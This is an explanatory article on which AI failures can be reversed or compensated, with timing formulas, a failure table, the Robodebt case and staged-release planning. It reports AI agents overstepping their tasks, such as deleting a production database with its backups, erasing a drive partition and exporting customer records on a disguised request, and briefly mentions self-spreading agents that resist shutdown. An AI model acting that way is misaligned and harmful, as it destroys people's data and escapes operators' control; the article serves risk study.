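# Which AI failures are recoverable and how to keep them that way

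## What makes an AI failure recoverable

An AI failure happens when an AI system, or someone relying on one, causes harm that the system's operators did not intend. Failures range from a wrong charge on a bill to the loss of a company's records, and some writers include disasters that end a civilisation. A failure is recoverable if someone can still stop it and can either restore what mattered or compensate for the loss.

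A telephone company uses an AI model to answer billing questions and adjust accounts. At 8 a.m. it installs an updated version, which starts adding a charge that customers do not owe. Complaints reach the call centre by 10 a.m. Engineers trace the charges to the update at noon and restore the previous version at 2 p.m. They can do this because the company kept the old model's weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone needs to run the model. The billing system records every adjustment, so the company cancels or refunds the wrong charges that evening.

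A clinic uses an AI agent, which is an AI model that can use tools to run code, edit files, send messages and so on. A receptionist asks it to email appointment reminders, but it attaches the wrong file, and 300 strangers receive one another's diagnoses. The receptionist notices the mistake within five minutes, far sooner than the telephone company noticed its own. The clinic cuts off the agent's access to email and asks everyone to delete the attachment. Some do, but the people who have already read it still know what it said, and one of them has forwarded it.

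*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes similar cases among the 695 publicly reported failures it analyses in dealings between people and AI agents. An Amazon Alexa device recorded a Portland couple's private conversation and sent it to the husband's employee, and the couple found out only when the recipient told them. A financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records after receiving a request worded as routine administration, and the firm's log showed the export only after the data had gone. Wang and colleagues conclude that what a person can see, stop and undo depends on how the operator has set up the agent as well as on the model. The clinic model's mistake would have done no harm if its emails had waited in a drafts folder for approval.

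### Restoring and compensating

Reversibility describes how fully the state before a failure can be restored, who can restore it, and what resources that takes. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three strict requirements for restoring a state exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The party restoring it must already have the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The clinic still has complete patient files under its own control, but it fails the last requirement because the files were disclosed, which a backup cannot undo.

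An effect that nobody can undo may still be compensable, meaning that somebody can offset it, as a refund offsets a wrong charge. The telephone company restored the accounts of customers who had not yet paid by cancelling the charge. Customers who had paid were without the money for a day, and the refund offset that. Waghmare and Sufi add the condition that the cost of compensating must be bounded and knowable. If the wrong charge made somebody's rent payment bounce, refunding the charge does not cover the landlord's penalty, and the company may never learn of it.

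The remaining effects are those that nobody can restore or offset. Waghmare and Sufi put disclosure in this group, along with destruction that leaves nothing to recover from. A patient whose neighbours have learned of a diagnosis would probably not accept any sum as putting matters back where they were, although courts do award damages for breaches of privacy and the money helps.

Lists of "irreversible" actions tend to mix failures that can be restored with failures that can only be compensated, and an operator who treats them all alike will guard some actions too heavily and others too lightly. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* gives financial transactions, deletions and sent communications as examples of irreversible actions. A mistaken payment can usually be compensated. A deletion can be restored only if a copy exists. When Google's Antigravity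 agent set out to clear one project's cache, it erased an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and Wang and colleagues report that attempts at recovery largely failed. A mistaken message may be harmless or correctable with a second message, or it may be neither, like the clinic's attachment.

### Whose position

Whether an AI failure is recoverable depends on whether one considers the operator, the victim or society. The clinic's systems were back to normal by lunchtime, but nothing was back to normal for its patients. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) makes the same point about data breaches, which an operator may patch quickly while the violation of privacy persists.

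Wang and colleagues found that the person who delegates a task, the person harmed and the person who has to repair the damage are often different people. One agent, while testing what it could do with a booking system, removed another member from a waiting list. Its user asked it to undo this, but it could not. The user lost nothing, but the other member lost their place despite having no connection with the agent or the request.

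Even a successful restoration can move the harm to someone else. Waghmare and Sufi tested several ways of reversing an agent's edit to a file. Restoring the saved copy always returned the file to its starting state, but it also erased the later edit in every test that included one. Their definition of compensation has a related weakness, because the party authorizing the recovery decides whether the result is an acceptable equivalent. That party will often be the operator rather than the person harmed.

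European Union law considers harm to people when judging whether an AI system's outcomes are reversible. Article 7 of the AI Act gives the European Commission power to add uses of AI to the Act's list of high-risk systems. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, one factor the Commission must weigh is how easily an outcome can be corrected or reversed with the technical means available. Outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easily reversible. The rule is blunt, since wrongly blocking an account can infringe a right even if the account is reopened within the hour. But it prevents an operator from arguing that a good backup is enough to make such harm easily reversible.

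The standard for recoverability changes again when applied to society. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates severe disasters that a civilisation can recover from from permanent losses that it cannot. Its test is whether enough capacity remains to preserve or rebuild a viable human future, though not necessarily with today's institutions or technologies. A disaster can pass this test even if many of its victims are beyond help. The paper also describes humanity permanently losing its influence over the long-term course of civilisation, perhaps while people remain alive and materially well off. Individuals might then have no loss they could point to, although society could no longer change course.

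### Reversible failures can be grave

Reversibility is a poor guide to how severe a failure is. In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro took one of the company's AWS cloud services offline in mainland China for roughly thirteen hours. Outages are among the most reversible failures, but one that long can still do serious harm to people who depend on the service. In a much smaller incident that Wang and colleagues also record, a journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. The purchase would count as irreversible on the Partnership on AI's list because it was a financial transaction, but it did very little harm.

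Anyone judging a system has to ask both how severe a failure would be and whether it could be remedied. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for tracking dangerous capabilities, has separate criteria for the two. To justify the closest tracking, a capability must create a risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning people feel it at once or no feasible measure could remedy it. This second criterion also covers how quickly the harm is felt, which is not part of the definition of severity.

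### The recovery condition

Whether a failure stays recoverable depends on three periods of time. The detection lag runs from the start of the failure until someone able to act recognises it as one. At the telephone company this took four hours. The complaints at ten o'clock did not end the detection lag because the call-centre staff did not know the cause and could not withdraw the model. The response time runs from recognition until the damage stops growing, which took the engineers another two hours. The third period runs from the start of the failure to the point of no return, after which nobody can restore the earlier state at any acceptable cost.

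Write L for the detection lag, R for the response time and P for the time to the point of no return. The basic condition for recovery is then:

L + R < P

Climate science has a similar formula. In *Climate tipping points*, Lenton, Rockström and colleagues define the urgency of a situation as the time needed to react to an alert divided by the time left to intervene. If the ratio is above 1, they write, "we have lost control". They measure the time left from the alert, after the detection lag has passed, so it equals P − L. Requiring R / (P − L) to be below 1 gives the same condition.

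For the telephone company, P was probably weeks, so six hours left plenty of time. The clinic had a separate point of no return for each patient, the moment when a stranger opened the attachment. Some of those moments came within seconds, so five minutes, though fast, was still too slow. Wang and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a coding agent running in the programming tool Cursor deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS, along with its volume-level backups, in roughly nine seconds. A person could hardly have stopped the deletion in that time.

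The condition covers only timing and does not provide a way to restore what was lost. If an agent destroys the only copy of a file, P is zero, and a monitor that raises the alarm within a second cannot help recover it. What counts as an "acceptable cost" is also a judgement, so an operator and a victim may disagree about where the point of no return is.

How much a delay costs depends on the damage speed, which is how fast harm accumulates while the failure runs. The simplest assumption is a constant rate. Suppose the telephone company's wrong charges come to $2,000 an hour. Then:

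loss = rate × delay = $2,000 × (4 + 2) = $12,000

Each hour cut from the detection lag or the response time is worth $2,000. A company in this position can calculate the value of faster monitoring and spend accordingly.

Some damage grows faster the more of it there is. Suppose a faulty instruction passes from one AI agent to another, and the number of affected machines doubles every day. A seven-day delay multiplies that number by 2⁷, or 128, so ten affected machines become 1,280. A six-day delay would leave 640, so the seventh day adds as many affected machines as there were at the end of the sixth.

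Doubling also makes extra repair capacity less useful. Suppose a failure starts on ten machines and doubles every day, and the operator can repair at most 10,000 machines, beyond which recovery is hopeless. The failure reaches that limit in about ten days. Raising the limit to 100,000 machines gives the operator only a little over three more days, whereas a failure spreading at a constant rate would take about ten times as long to reach the new limit. Real spread eventually slows because the supply of machines is finite, but an operator cannot count on it slowing before the failure exceeds the repair limit.

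A response can still help after the deadline has passed. In 2019, Lenton and colleagues thought the world might already have lost control over whether some ice sheets tip into irreversible melting, but could still influence how fast they melt. The melting could take ten thousand years at 1.5°C of warming and less than a thousand above 2°C. Likewise, an operator who can no longer restore anything may still be able to slow the damage, giving the people it will affect time to adapt.

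### Where the question comes from

Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part passes quickly to others. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) applied this tradition of accident research to AI. It argues that the chance of a timely human intervention depends on the delay between an AI system's output and its effect, how observable the system's state is, how much attention the operators pay, and whether they can correct the problems they find. Observability and attention largely set the detection lag, and the ability to correct problems largely sets the response time. The paper also warns that operators of a reliable automated system watch it less and lose practice in running things by hand. Both the detection lag and the response time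 can therefore lengthen during the years when nothing goes wrong.

Economists began studying irreversibility in work on investment and the environment. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) traces the idea to Arrow and Fisher (1974) and Dixit and Pindyck (1994), who showed that when an irreversible choice has uncertain results, being able to decide later has value that an ordinary calculation of expected gains leaves out.

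Most safety engineering improves by studying past failures, but writers on catastrophe worry that this method breaks down when a failure allows no second try. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its framework that experience from earlier deployments is an important source of information about existing risks, but that new risks of severe harm may require significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred. Sienicki and Sienicki caution against assuming that a failure is unrecoverable merely because it is severe. They argue that the start of the failure, its spread, the collapse of each safeguard and the loss of every realistic way back each need separate evidence.

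## Sorting failures by reversibility, detection lag and damage speed

Whoever runs an AI system can estimate, before anything goes wrong, whether the condition L + R < P would hold for each failure the system might have. Rough figures are usually enough. Williams and Yampolskiy ask for the delay between an AI system's output and its effect only to an order of magnitude, in minutes, hours or days, and the same precision works for the other quantities. The procedure has five steps:

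1. Name the failure as an event that starts at some moment. "The model begins rejecting qualified applicants" will do, whereas "bias" has no starting time and so no detection lag.
2. Trace the effects to everyone they would reach, including people who have no dealings with the operator.
3. Estimate the reversibility, detection lag and damage speed. For reversibility, use the cost of restoring one typical case.
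4. Find the point of no return for each group of people the failure would harm.
5. Record who could reverse the failure, what they would need and how long they would take, which gives the response time.

Suppose a university uses an AI model to sift applications for a master's degree. In October an update makes the model reject anyone whose transcript uses an unfamiliar grading scale. It wrongly rejects about ten qualified people a day, so the damage speed is constant. The detection lag could be many months, because applicants cannot tell a wrong rejection from a right one and the university never meets the people it turned away. Reversing a rejection is easy while places remain, because staff only have to reread the application.

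For the tracing step, Williams and Yampolskiy sort victims by their distance from the system: operators first, then users and other staff, then bystanders, and finally future generations. The bystanders here are the students who received places that would otherwise have gone to someone else. The failure doesn't harm them, but the university would if it withdrew their offers as a remedy.

Some rejected applicants reach the point of no return when they accept an offer elsewhere, and the rest reach it when the course fills in May, seven months after the update. If the university reviews admissions only once a year, in July, the detection lag alone is nine months and the condition fails. A monthly check on a sample of rejections would cut the lag to about a month. The fifth step may then reveal an earlier deadline. If the university deletes rejected applications after 90 days, staff can reread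 them only until then.

When L + R and P differ by a factor of ten or more, rough estimates are enough to tell which is larger. When both come to "a few days", the operator has to measure them more precisely, for example by staging the failure as a drill. The longer of L and R largely determines their sum, so an operator that takes a month to notice a failure gains almost nothing by cutting its response from two hours to one.

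### What published schemes measure

Williams and Yampolskiy's own scheme is strongest on detection. It rates four conditions for timely human intervention: time delay, observability, human attention and correctability. Observability runs from 0 for a complete black box to 5 for a system whose relevant workings are trivial to understand. Human attention is the time an operator spends monitoring each day when nothing seems wrong, or the interval between checks. Correctability runs from 0 for impossible to 5 for trivially easy. They give a robot vacuum cleaner a delay of seconds, an observability of 3 and attention at intervals of weeks. They rate its correctability 5 because its owner can reset it, replace it or clean by hand.

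Correctability here means how easily people can take back control, through an off switch or a backup system. It does not cover undoing what the system has already done. The clinic whose agent emailed diagnoses to strangers would score high, because it could cut off the agent's access and send reminders by hand. The indicators also leave out how fast harm grows after the first effect.

Partnership on AI sets its reversibility table beside two others, one for stakes (how serious the consequences could be) and one for affordances (what an agent's design enables it to do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions). Separating stakes from reversibility is sensible because some irreversible actions, such as buying a dozen eggs, are trivial. But the reversibility table has only two levels, although finer scales exist, including one that sorts agents' actions into five classes.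 It also classes actions taken through another company's software as "reversible", while noting that their reversibility is conditional. None of the three tables includes time, so an agent that deletes one record an hour gets the same rating as one that deletes a million in a second.

Article 7 of the European Union's AI Act lists eleven criteria for the Commission to consider, one of which is how easily an outcome can be corrected or reversed. Others include whether a human can override the system, whether people can opt out of its decisions, and how much power they have compared with the organisation using it. The Commission must also consider whether existing law offers effective redress, but it may not count claims for damages. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended Articles 6 and 10 in July and left Article 7 unchanged, but it postponed the duties attached to the Act's list of high-risk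 uses until 2 December 2027.

Several of these criteria relate indirectly to detection, since people who depend on a decision and have little power may struggle to get an error noticed. None directly covers how long an error would go unnoticed or how fast its harm would grow. Article 7 also rates uses of AI rather than failures, although some failures within a single use, such as sifting applications, are easy to reverse and others are not.

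Damage speed appears in the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI models. Its list of features that contribute to a systemic risk includes "high velocity", meaning that the risk may materialise faster than anyone can mitigate it. The list also includes chain reactions and changes that are difficult or impossible to reverse, but nothing equivalent to detection lag.

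The code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents start only when a developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The developer then has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health or property. A developer that takes a year to notice a failure can still meet every deadline. But the initial report must give the incident's start date, so the authorities can at least estimate the detection lag.

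### Eight types of failure

The table applies the procedure to eight types of failure. The entries are rough judgements about a typical case, and an operator with its own measurements should use those instead.

| Failure | Reversibility | Detection lag | Damage speed | Likeliest remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes data | Hours of work if a separate copy exists; otherwise often none | Minutes to days | A whole database in seconds | Restore a copy that the agent could not reach |
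| Bad model update | Minutes to hours for the model; longer for its effects | Hours to weeks | Constant, in proportion to use | Return to the earlier version, then correct its successor's outputs |
| Wrong automated decisions about people | Money can be repaid; lost homes, health or years often cannot | Months to years | Constant, up to thousands of people a week | Stop the system, reopen every decision, refund and compensate |
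| Leaked private data | None once someone has read it | Minutes to months | First readers within seconds, then further copies | Cut off access, ask for deletion, warn and compensate the people exposed |
| Cascade between trading agents | Partial, if the exchange cancels trades | Seconds to minutes | Growing, over minutes | Automatic halt, then cancellation of some trades |
| Released or stolen weights | None once others hold copies | None for a deliberate release; days to months for a theft | Many copies within hours | Prevention; afterwards, defences against misuse |
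| Self-spreading agents | Hours for one machine; perhaps none for the whole population | Hours to weeks | Growing, perhaps doubling within hours or days | Isolate machines, cancel stolen passwords, remove copies |
| Loss of human skill | Months to years of retraining, while teachers remain | Years | Slow, over months to years | Regular practice without the AI |

How bad a failure is depends on more than speed, since a separate copy can undo even an instant deletion. Trading cascades leave little time for a human decision. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) includes the Flash Crash of May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index dropped about 9% for 36 minutes because trading programs could not cope with a large volume of strategically placed trades. Later fixes did not prevent more flash crashes in 2015.

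Loss of skill and wrong decisions about people do damage slowly enough that an ordinary monthly check could catch them in time. They continue for years because nobody checks, or because nobody with authority acts on the result. Lost skill can also contribute to a gradual loss of human influence, which is even harder to put a date on. When model weights are released, the developer knows immediately, but P is also close to zero.

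Estimates for self-spreading agents are the least certain. In 2025, OpenAI classed the ability to replicate, resist shutdown and acquire resources as needing more research, rather than as one of the capabilities it tracks most closely. Comparisons with computer worms suggest fast growth, but an agent that needs expensive hardware would have fewer machines to spread to.

### Robodebt

Robodebt, the automated debt-collection system that the Australian government used between July 2015 and November 2019, made wrong decisions about people for more than four years (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Federal Court of Australia, 2021). The error was in a sum that a clerk could have done on paper, and simple automation produced it without a trained model.

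According to ZDNet's *Federal Court approves AU$112m compensation in settlement for robo-debt failure*, the system calculated a person's fortnightly pay from their annual salary instead of what they had received over time. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would count A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight of unemployment, and the government would demand benefits back with a 10% recovery fee.

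The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from roughly 433,000 people (Jenkins, 2021, *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds*). It used private debt collectors to help recover about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, an average of just under A$2,000 each. Eureka Street's *Robodebt anatomy of a scandal* gives a higher count of victims, with 526,000 people receiving demands for money they did not owe.

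Detection took about eighteen months if public criticism counts as detection, and more than four years if only the government's recognition does. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government nonetheless continued it until November 2019, when it announced it would stop raising debts solely on the basis of averaged income. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a later government of the opposing party accused its predecessor's ministers of dismissing or ignoring warnings from victims, public servants, community organisations and legal experts for almost five years.

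Those years count as detection lag if the people in charge did not know the scheme was unlawful, and as response time if they did. L + R was about 52 months either way. The headnote to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) refers both to ministers and officials failing to ascertain that the scheme was unlawful and to "knowledge of or reckless indifference to such unlawfulness". Better monitoring might have helped officials who did not know, but it would not have stopped those who knew and carried on.

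A$1.763 billion over 52 months is about A$34 million a month. If the debts had built up evenly, stopping the scheme at the end of 2016 would have prevented about two-thirds of them. The real rate must have varied, but ignoring the early criticism clearly did a lot of harm.

Much of the money was recoverable. In 2020 the government decided to reduce to zero every debt that relied on averaging. It promised to refund the A$751 million, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, and a class action settlement added A$112 million. The Royal Commission later uncovered new evidence, and in June 2026 the court set aside the original settlement and approved a new one, almost eleven years after the scheme began.

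No settlement could give people back the years they spent under a false debt. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that the scheme was linked to suicides. The scheme also cost the government A$565.2 million, according to Eureka Street, when it was supposed to raise A$1.7 billion.

An official sorting this failure in 2015 might well have rated it as mild, because a wrong debt can be cancelled and a payment refunded. The tracing step could have changed that rating, because many people on benefits have no savings to pay a false debt while they dispute it, and they can suffer irreversible harm long before a refund arrives.

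### Where the estimates go wrong

Different people will fill in the table differently. Scott and Yampolskiy classify failures by consequences, human intention, preventability and the stage of development at which they arose, and they acknowledge that ratings of intention and preventability are unavoidably subjective. They do not rate reversibility, but there is no reason to expect raters to agree more about it.

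Careful analysts can differ widely on the maximum damage an AI failure could cause. Williams and Yampolskiy give the example of an AI component that controls the cooling of a nuclear plant. One analyst puts the maximum damage at a lost day of production, because a backup system will take over. Another considers that the backup might also fail, and puts it at the loss of the reactor core. A third considers that the containment might fail too, and puts it at harm to millions of people. Averaging these estimates would be pointless because the analysts disagree about which safeguards will hold. Each should list the safeguards they are relying on so that they can debate those.

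Even a worst-case estimate can be too low. To find the maximum damage a component could do, Williams and Yampolskiy imagine a hostile person taking control of it and causing as much harm as possible. For a robot vacuum cleaner, they put the damage at about $200, mostly from knocked-over furniture or a ruined robot. After they wrote this, a similar robot got tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to free them.

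Some failures will be missing from the table because nobody thought of them. Srikumar, in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, argues that constraints on agents depend on people predicting failures, and that monitoring is for the failures they cannot predict. An operator should therefore keep some general monitoring even if every failure on its list looks easy to reverse.

One failure can also remove the remedy for another. An insurer can withdraw a bad model update within hours and have its staff process claims by hand in the meantime. But if the staff have not handled a claim in five years, the insurer must either issue wrong decisions or stop deciding claims until the update is withdrawn. The bad update and the staff's loss of practice each looked recoverable when rated separately. Eight types of failure make 28 pairs, so an operator can check in a short meeting whether one failure in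 any pair would disable the other's remedy.

The number of actions matters as well. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, show how small risks add up. If each of N actions has an independent probability p of causing an irreversible loss, the probability of at least one such loss is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in 10,000, the probability of at least one loss is about 10% after 1,000 actions and 63% after 10,000, and a loss is almost certain after 100,000. An agent that performs 1,000 actions a day reaches 63% in ten days, but an inspector who sampled a hundred of its actions would probably find nothing wrong. These figures assume that losses are independent, which is doubtful because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. For the same average risk per action, shared mistakes make both a month without losses and a month with hundreds of them more likely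 than the formula suggests.

Failures that are individually reversible can become irreversible when they occur faster than people can correct them. Suppose a housing office's AI system wrongly stops 100 people's rent support every working day, and staff can correct 60 cases a day. The backlog grows by 40 cases a day and reaches 4,000 after 100 working days. A new case then waits about 67 working days, or three months. A tenant whose landlord will evict them after two months of missed rent loses their home before anyone opens the file, even though correcting the mistake would take a few minutes.

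## Releasing a system in stages

The housing office could have avoided its backlog by trying the system on one tenant in twenty. The system would then have made about five wrong decisions a day, which staff could easily have corrected. In a staged release like this, the operator gradually extends a system to more users or gives it wider permissions, checking the results before each step. The drawback is that the other tenants have to wait for any benefit the system brings. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends largely on how much of the harm would be reversible.

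### The value of waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a separate paper by Claude Henry the same year showed that the option of deciding later can be worth having even when waiting has drawbacks. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) reduces the problem to two periods. A landowner can develop wild land now, which removes the second decision, or leave it alone and decide again in the second period, when the benefits of each course are known.

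The same reasoning applies to an AI system. Suppose a release will gain 10 if the system is safe and lose 100 if it is harmful, and the chance of harm is 8%. Then:

launch now = 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 100 = 1.2

The result is positive, so an ordinary calculation of expected gains favours launching. But suppose the company could wait, give up 2 of the gains, and find out whether the system is harmful. It would launch only a safe one:

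wait and learn = 0.92 × (10 − 2) + 0.08 × 0 = 7.36

Waiting is worth about six times as much. Now suppose the company could reverse the harm, so that a harmful release cost it 5 in total rather than 100:

launch now, with reversible harm = 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 5 = 8.8

Launching now wins, because waiting is still worth only 7.36. The two choices are equal when a harmful release costs 23.

Waiting helps in this example only because the company learns from it. If it waited without learning, it would face the same risk for a smaller gain. Launching would then have an expected value of 0.92 × 8 − 0.08 × 100 = −0.64, so the company would do better to drop the project and get zero. Fisher defines option value as the difference between the value of waiting with learning and the value of waiting without it, which here is 7.36 − 0 = 7.36. Investment theorists compare waiting with the best decision available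 today, which gives 7.36 − 1.2 = 6.16. Fisher treats the two measures as equivalent, but they agree only when launching immediately is worth no more than waiting without learning.

Even a weak check can make waiting the better choice. If the company's check catches a quarter of harmful systems and never rejects a safe one, waiting is worth 1.36, slightly more than launching now. This result does not depend on risk aversion, as Fisher points out, since the example only adds up expected gains.

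The original proofs covered all-or-nothing choices and benefits that rise in a straight line, but a staged release involves choosing how far to go. Later economists found cases in which the prospect of learning should make people commit more at the start. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the case for holding back still applies in most such problems and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. Fisher was defending his own result, but an operator doesn't need it to be universal because it can put its own figures into the sums above.

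### Learning from time and learning from use

Developers can learn some things about a system by waiting, as researchers publish new tests, other companies have accidents, and slow side effects appear among existing users. They can learn other things, such as what customers complain about in a billing model, only when people use the system.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a society that learns about a technology's dangers over time, whatever companies and regulators do. The best course in the model is to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later.

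In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) studied the opposite case, in which a company learns only by scaling up. They found that when harms are rare and extreme, each step without a disaster makes the company a little more confident, so it continues past the point where a regulator with the same evidence would stop. A hard limit on scale prevents this, but a tax that rises steadily with scale can fail badly because the company may remain just optimistic enough to keep paying it.

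*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both ways of learning. In its model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which at the start. In each period, a company chooses how widely to use it. Wider use helps society if the technology is beneficial and hurts it otherwise. The company is too eager to expand use, either because it receives an outsized share of the gains or because it bears only part of the harm. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, who cannot tell what else the company knows.

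The regulator caps scale for each period and revises the cap as evidence comes in. It sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information. The company may choose any scale up to the cap without paying a tax. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this "adaptive speed limit" gives society the best worst-case guarantee of any policy they consider, including taxes and subsidies. The guarantee holds whatever the company has learned and however strongly it favours scaling up.

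The proof first shows that no policy can guarantee more than direct control by the regulator, because the company might have no extra information. It then shows that the cap guarantees at least as much. A company that stays below the cap has either seen bad news or wants to remain small in case bad news arrives. Since the company wants scale more than society does, any caution that benefits the company also benefits society. A second theorem shows that, if scale comes in a finite number of levels, then of the policies with this guarantee, the cap is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway. This matters because a company that expects the regulator to relent may behave differently from the start.

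These results assume that scale can never be reduced. That assumption fits open-weight models, which their developers cannot recall, and knowledge of how to build something dangerous. It fits a model on a company's own servers less well, because the company can withdraw it within hours. A company that can also repair the effects is closer to the example in which the loss from harm is 5, so it has less reason to go slowly.

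The model has only one company, so it omits competition, and it assumes the regulator can always observe scale and enforce the cap. The theorem concerns the worst case, so another policy might do better on average. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the cap, and they suggest that AI may not yet be close to needing one. They also describe a version in which people can make a harmful technology safe, though this is harder at larger scale. In that version, going slowly gives people time to make repairs as well as to learn, and an adaptive cap still gives the best guarantee.

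*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a business deciding whether to install an AI system now, run a pilot or wait. In the model, a pilot is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of what the business learns exceeds the pilot's cost. Tewari, a venture investor, assumes that an abandoned pilot loses only what the business spent on it. That may be reasonable for software that sorts invoices, but a pilot of the clinic's email agent could have disclosed the same diagnoses to strangers.

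### The steps

An online retailer wants an AI agent to answer its customers and issue refunds. It expects a million uses a day once everyone has access. Before starting, it writes down what would make it advance or stop at each step, because those decisions will be harder once people have a launch date to defend. A reasonable plan has four steps:

1. Internal use. Staff play the part of customers, using test accounts that cannot send real money. The retailer advances when they have tried every type of request, found no serious failure and practised switching the agent off. It stops if the agent takes any action outside its permissions.
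2. Trusted testers. A few thousand customers who have agreed to take part use the agent for real purchases, with a low ceiling on refunds. The retailer advances after a set number of uses without a serious failure, provided that staff have investigated every report. One serious failure stops the trial.
3. A small share of traffic. The retailer gives the agent to 5% of customers, chosen at random, while the others keep the old service. It advances if refunds, complaints and repeat enquiries in the two groups stay within a margin it set beforehand. A larger gap stops the trial automatically.
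4. Everyone. The retailer moves to 25%, then 50%, then all customers, keeping the same stopping rules and the old service ready at each increase.

A serious failure here might be sending a refund to the wrong person or disclosing someone's address. For minor errors, the retailer could require the agent to do no worse than human staff. Passing laboratory tests should not be enough to skip a step, since OpenAI had to withdraw a 2025 update to its GPT-4o model that had passed its tests.

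Random selection in the third step is useful because it creates a comparison group, which CrowdStrike lacked when it sent a faulty security update to all its customers at once in 2024. Without a comparison group, releasing an update to fewer customers may not reduce the total harm. If the telephone company had given its update to 1% of customers, the wrong charges would have come to $20 an hour instead of $2,000, but complaints would also have arrived a hundred times more slowly. If engineers needed the same number of complaints to recognise the problem, they would have taken 400 hours instead of four, and the wrong charges would still have reached $8,000.

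In that case the small stage would save money only during the two-hour response, when the charges would come to $40 instead of $4,000. It would save much more if the engineers compared the bills of the 1% with everyone else's each hour, because an unexplained charge on one group's bills would stand out long before customers complained. Without that comparison, the company might well release the faulty update to everyone before the 400 hours are up.

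Permissions can grow in stages too. The clinic could first let its agent draft reminders, then send them after a receptionist approves each one, and later send routine reminders without approval. It should treat each new permission as a new release, because months of good drafts are little evidence of what will happen when nobody reads the reminders before they go out.

### How much a stage can show

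By Shu and Wei's formula, n independent uses, each with a probability p of causing a serious failure, have a probability of (1 − p)^n of producing none. To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, a stage of n uses would have a more than 95% chance of producing at least one failure. To show that failures are rarer than 1 in 100,000, an operator therefore needs about 300,000 uses without a failure.

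For the retailer, three failure-free stages would give these limits:

| Stage | Uses | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at that rate after full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, 15 days | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Trusted testers, 30 days | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 5% of customers, 30 days | 1,500,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 2 |

The last column gives upper limits, so the true number might be zero. But a retailer that launched after two perfect weeks of staff testing could not rule out 100 serious failures a day. Whether even ten or two a day would be acceptable depends on the kind of failure. The retailer could easily correct ten mistaken refunds, but if it disclosed ten addresses, a violent former partner might have been looking for one of them.

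One failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the retailer would need about 474,000 uses, including the one that failed, to support the same claim of 1 in 100,000. If the retailer changes the agent to fix the problem, the count should, strictly speaking, restart from zero, because the changed agent is a different system. A company that updates its model every fortnight may never collect 300,000 uses of one version. It can argue that a small change leaves most of the earlier evidence valid, but the formula doesn't support that argument.

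The formula also assumes that someone notices every failure. If staff notice only one in ten, 300,000 uses provide as much evidence as 30,000 fully checked ones. The retailer can estimate that share by planting known errors and counting how many its staff find.

It is harder to ensure that the uses are independent. Suppose 300 testers each use the agent a thousand times, and it fails only for people whose names contain certain characters. Each tester's thousand uses then provide little more evidence than one. The trial has sampled 300 people, not 300,000 independent uses, so the rule gives an upper limit of about 1 in 100 on the share of people affected. It doesn't support a limit of 1 in 100,000 on the share of uses affected. Adding testers would help more than having the same testers use the agent more often.

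A stage cannot reveal a harm that takes longer to appear than the stage lasts, however many users it includes. If customers discover some wrong refunds only on a quarterly statement, a 30-day trial with a million customers could miss them. For each failure on its list, an operator can compare the stage's length with the time from the first error to the first visible sign. If the stage is shorter, the operator can extend it or look for an earlier sign.

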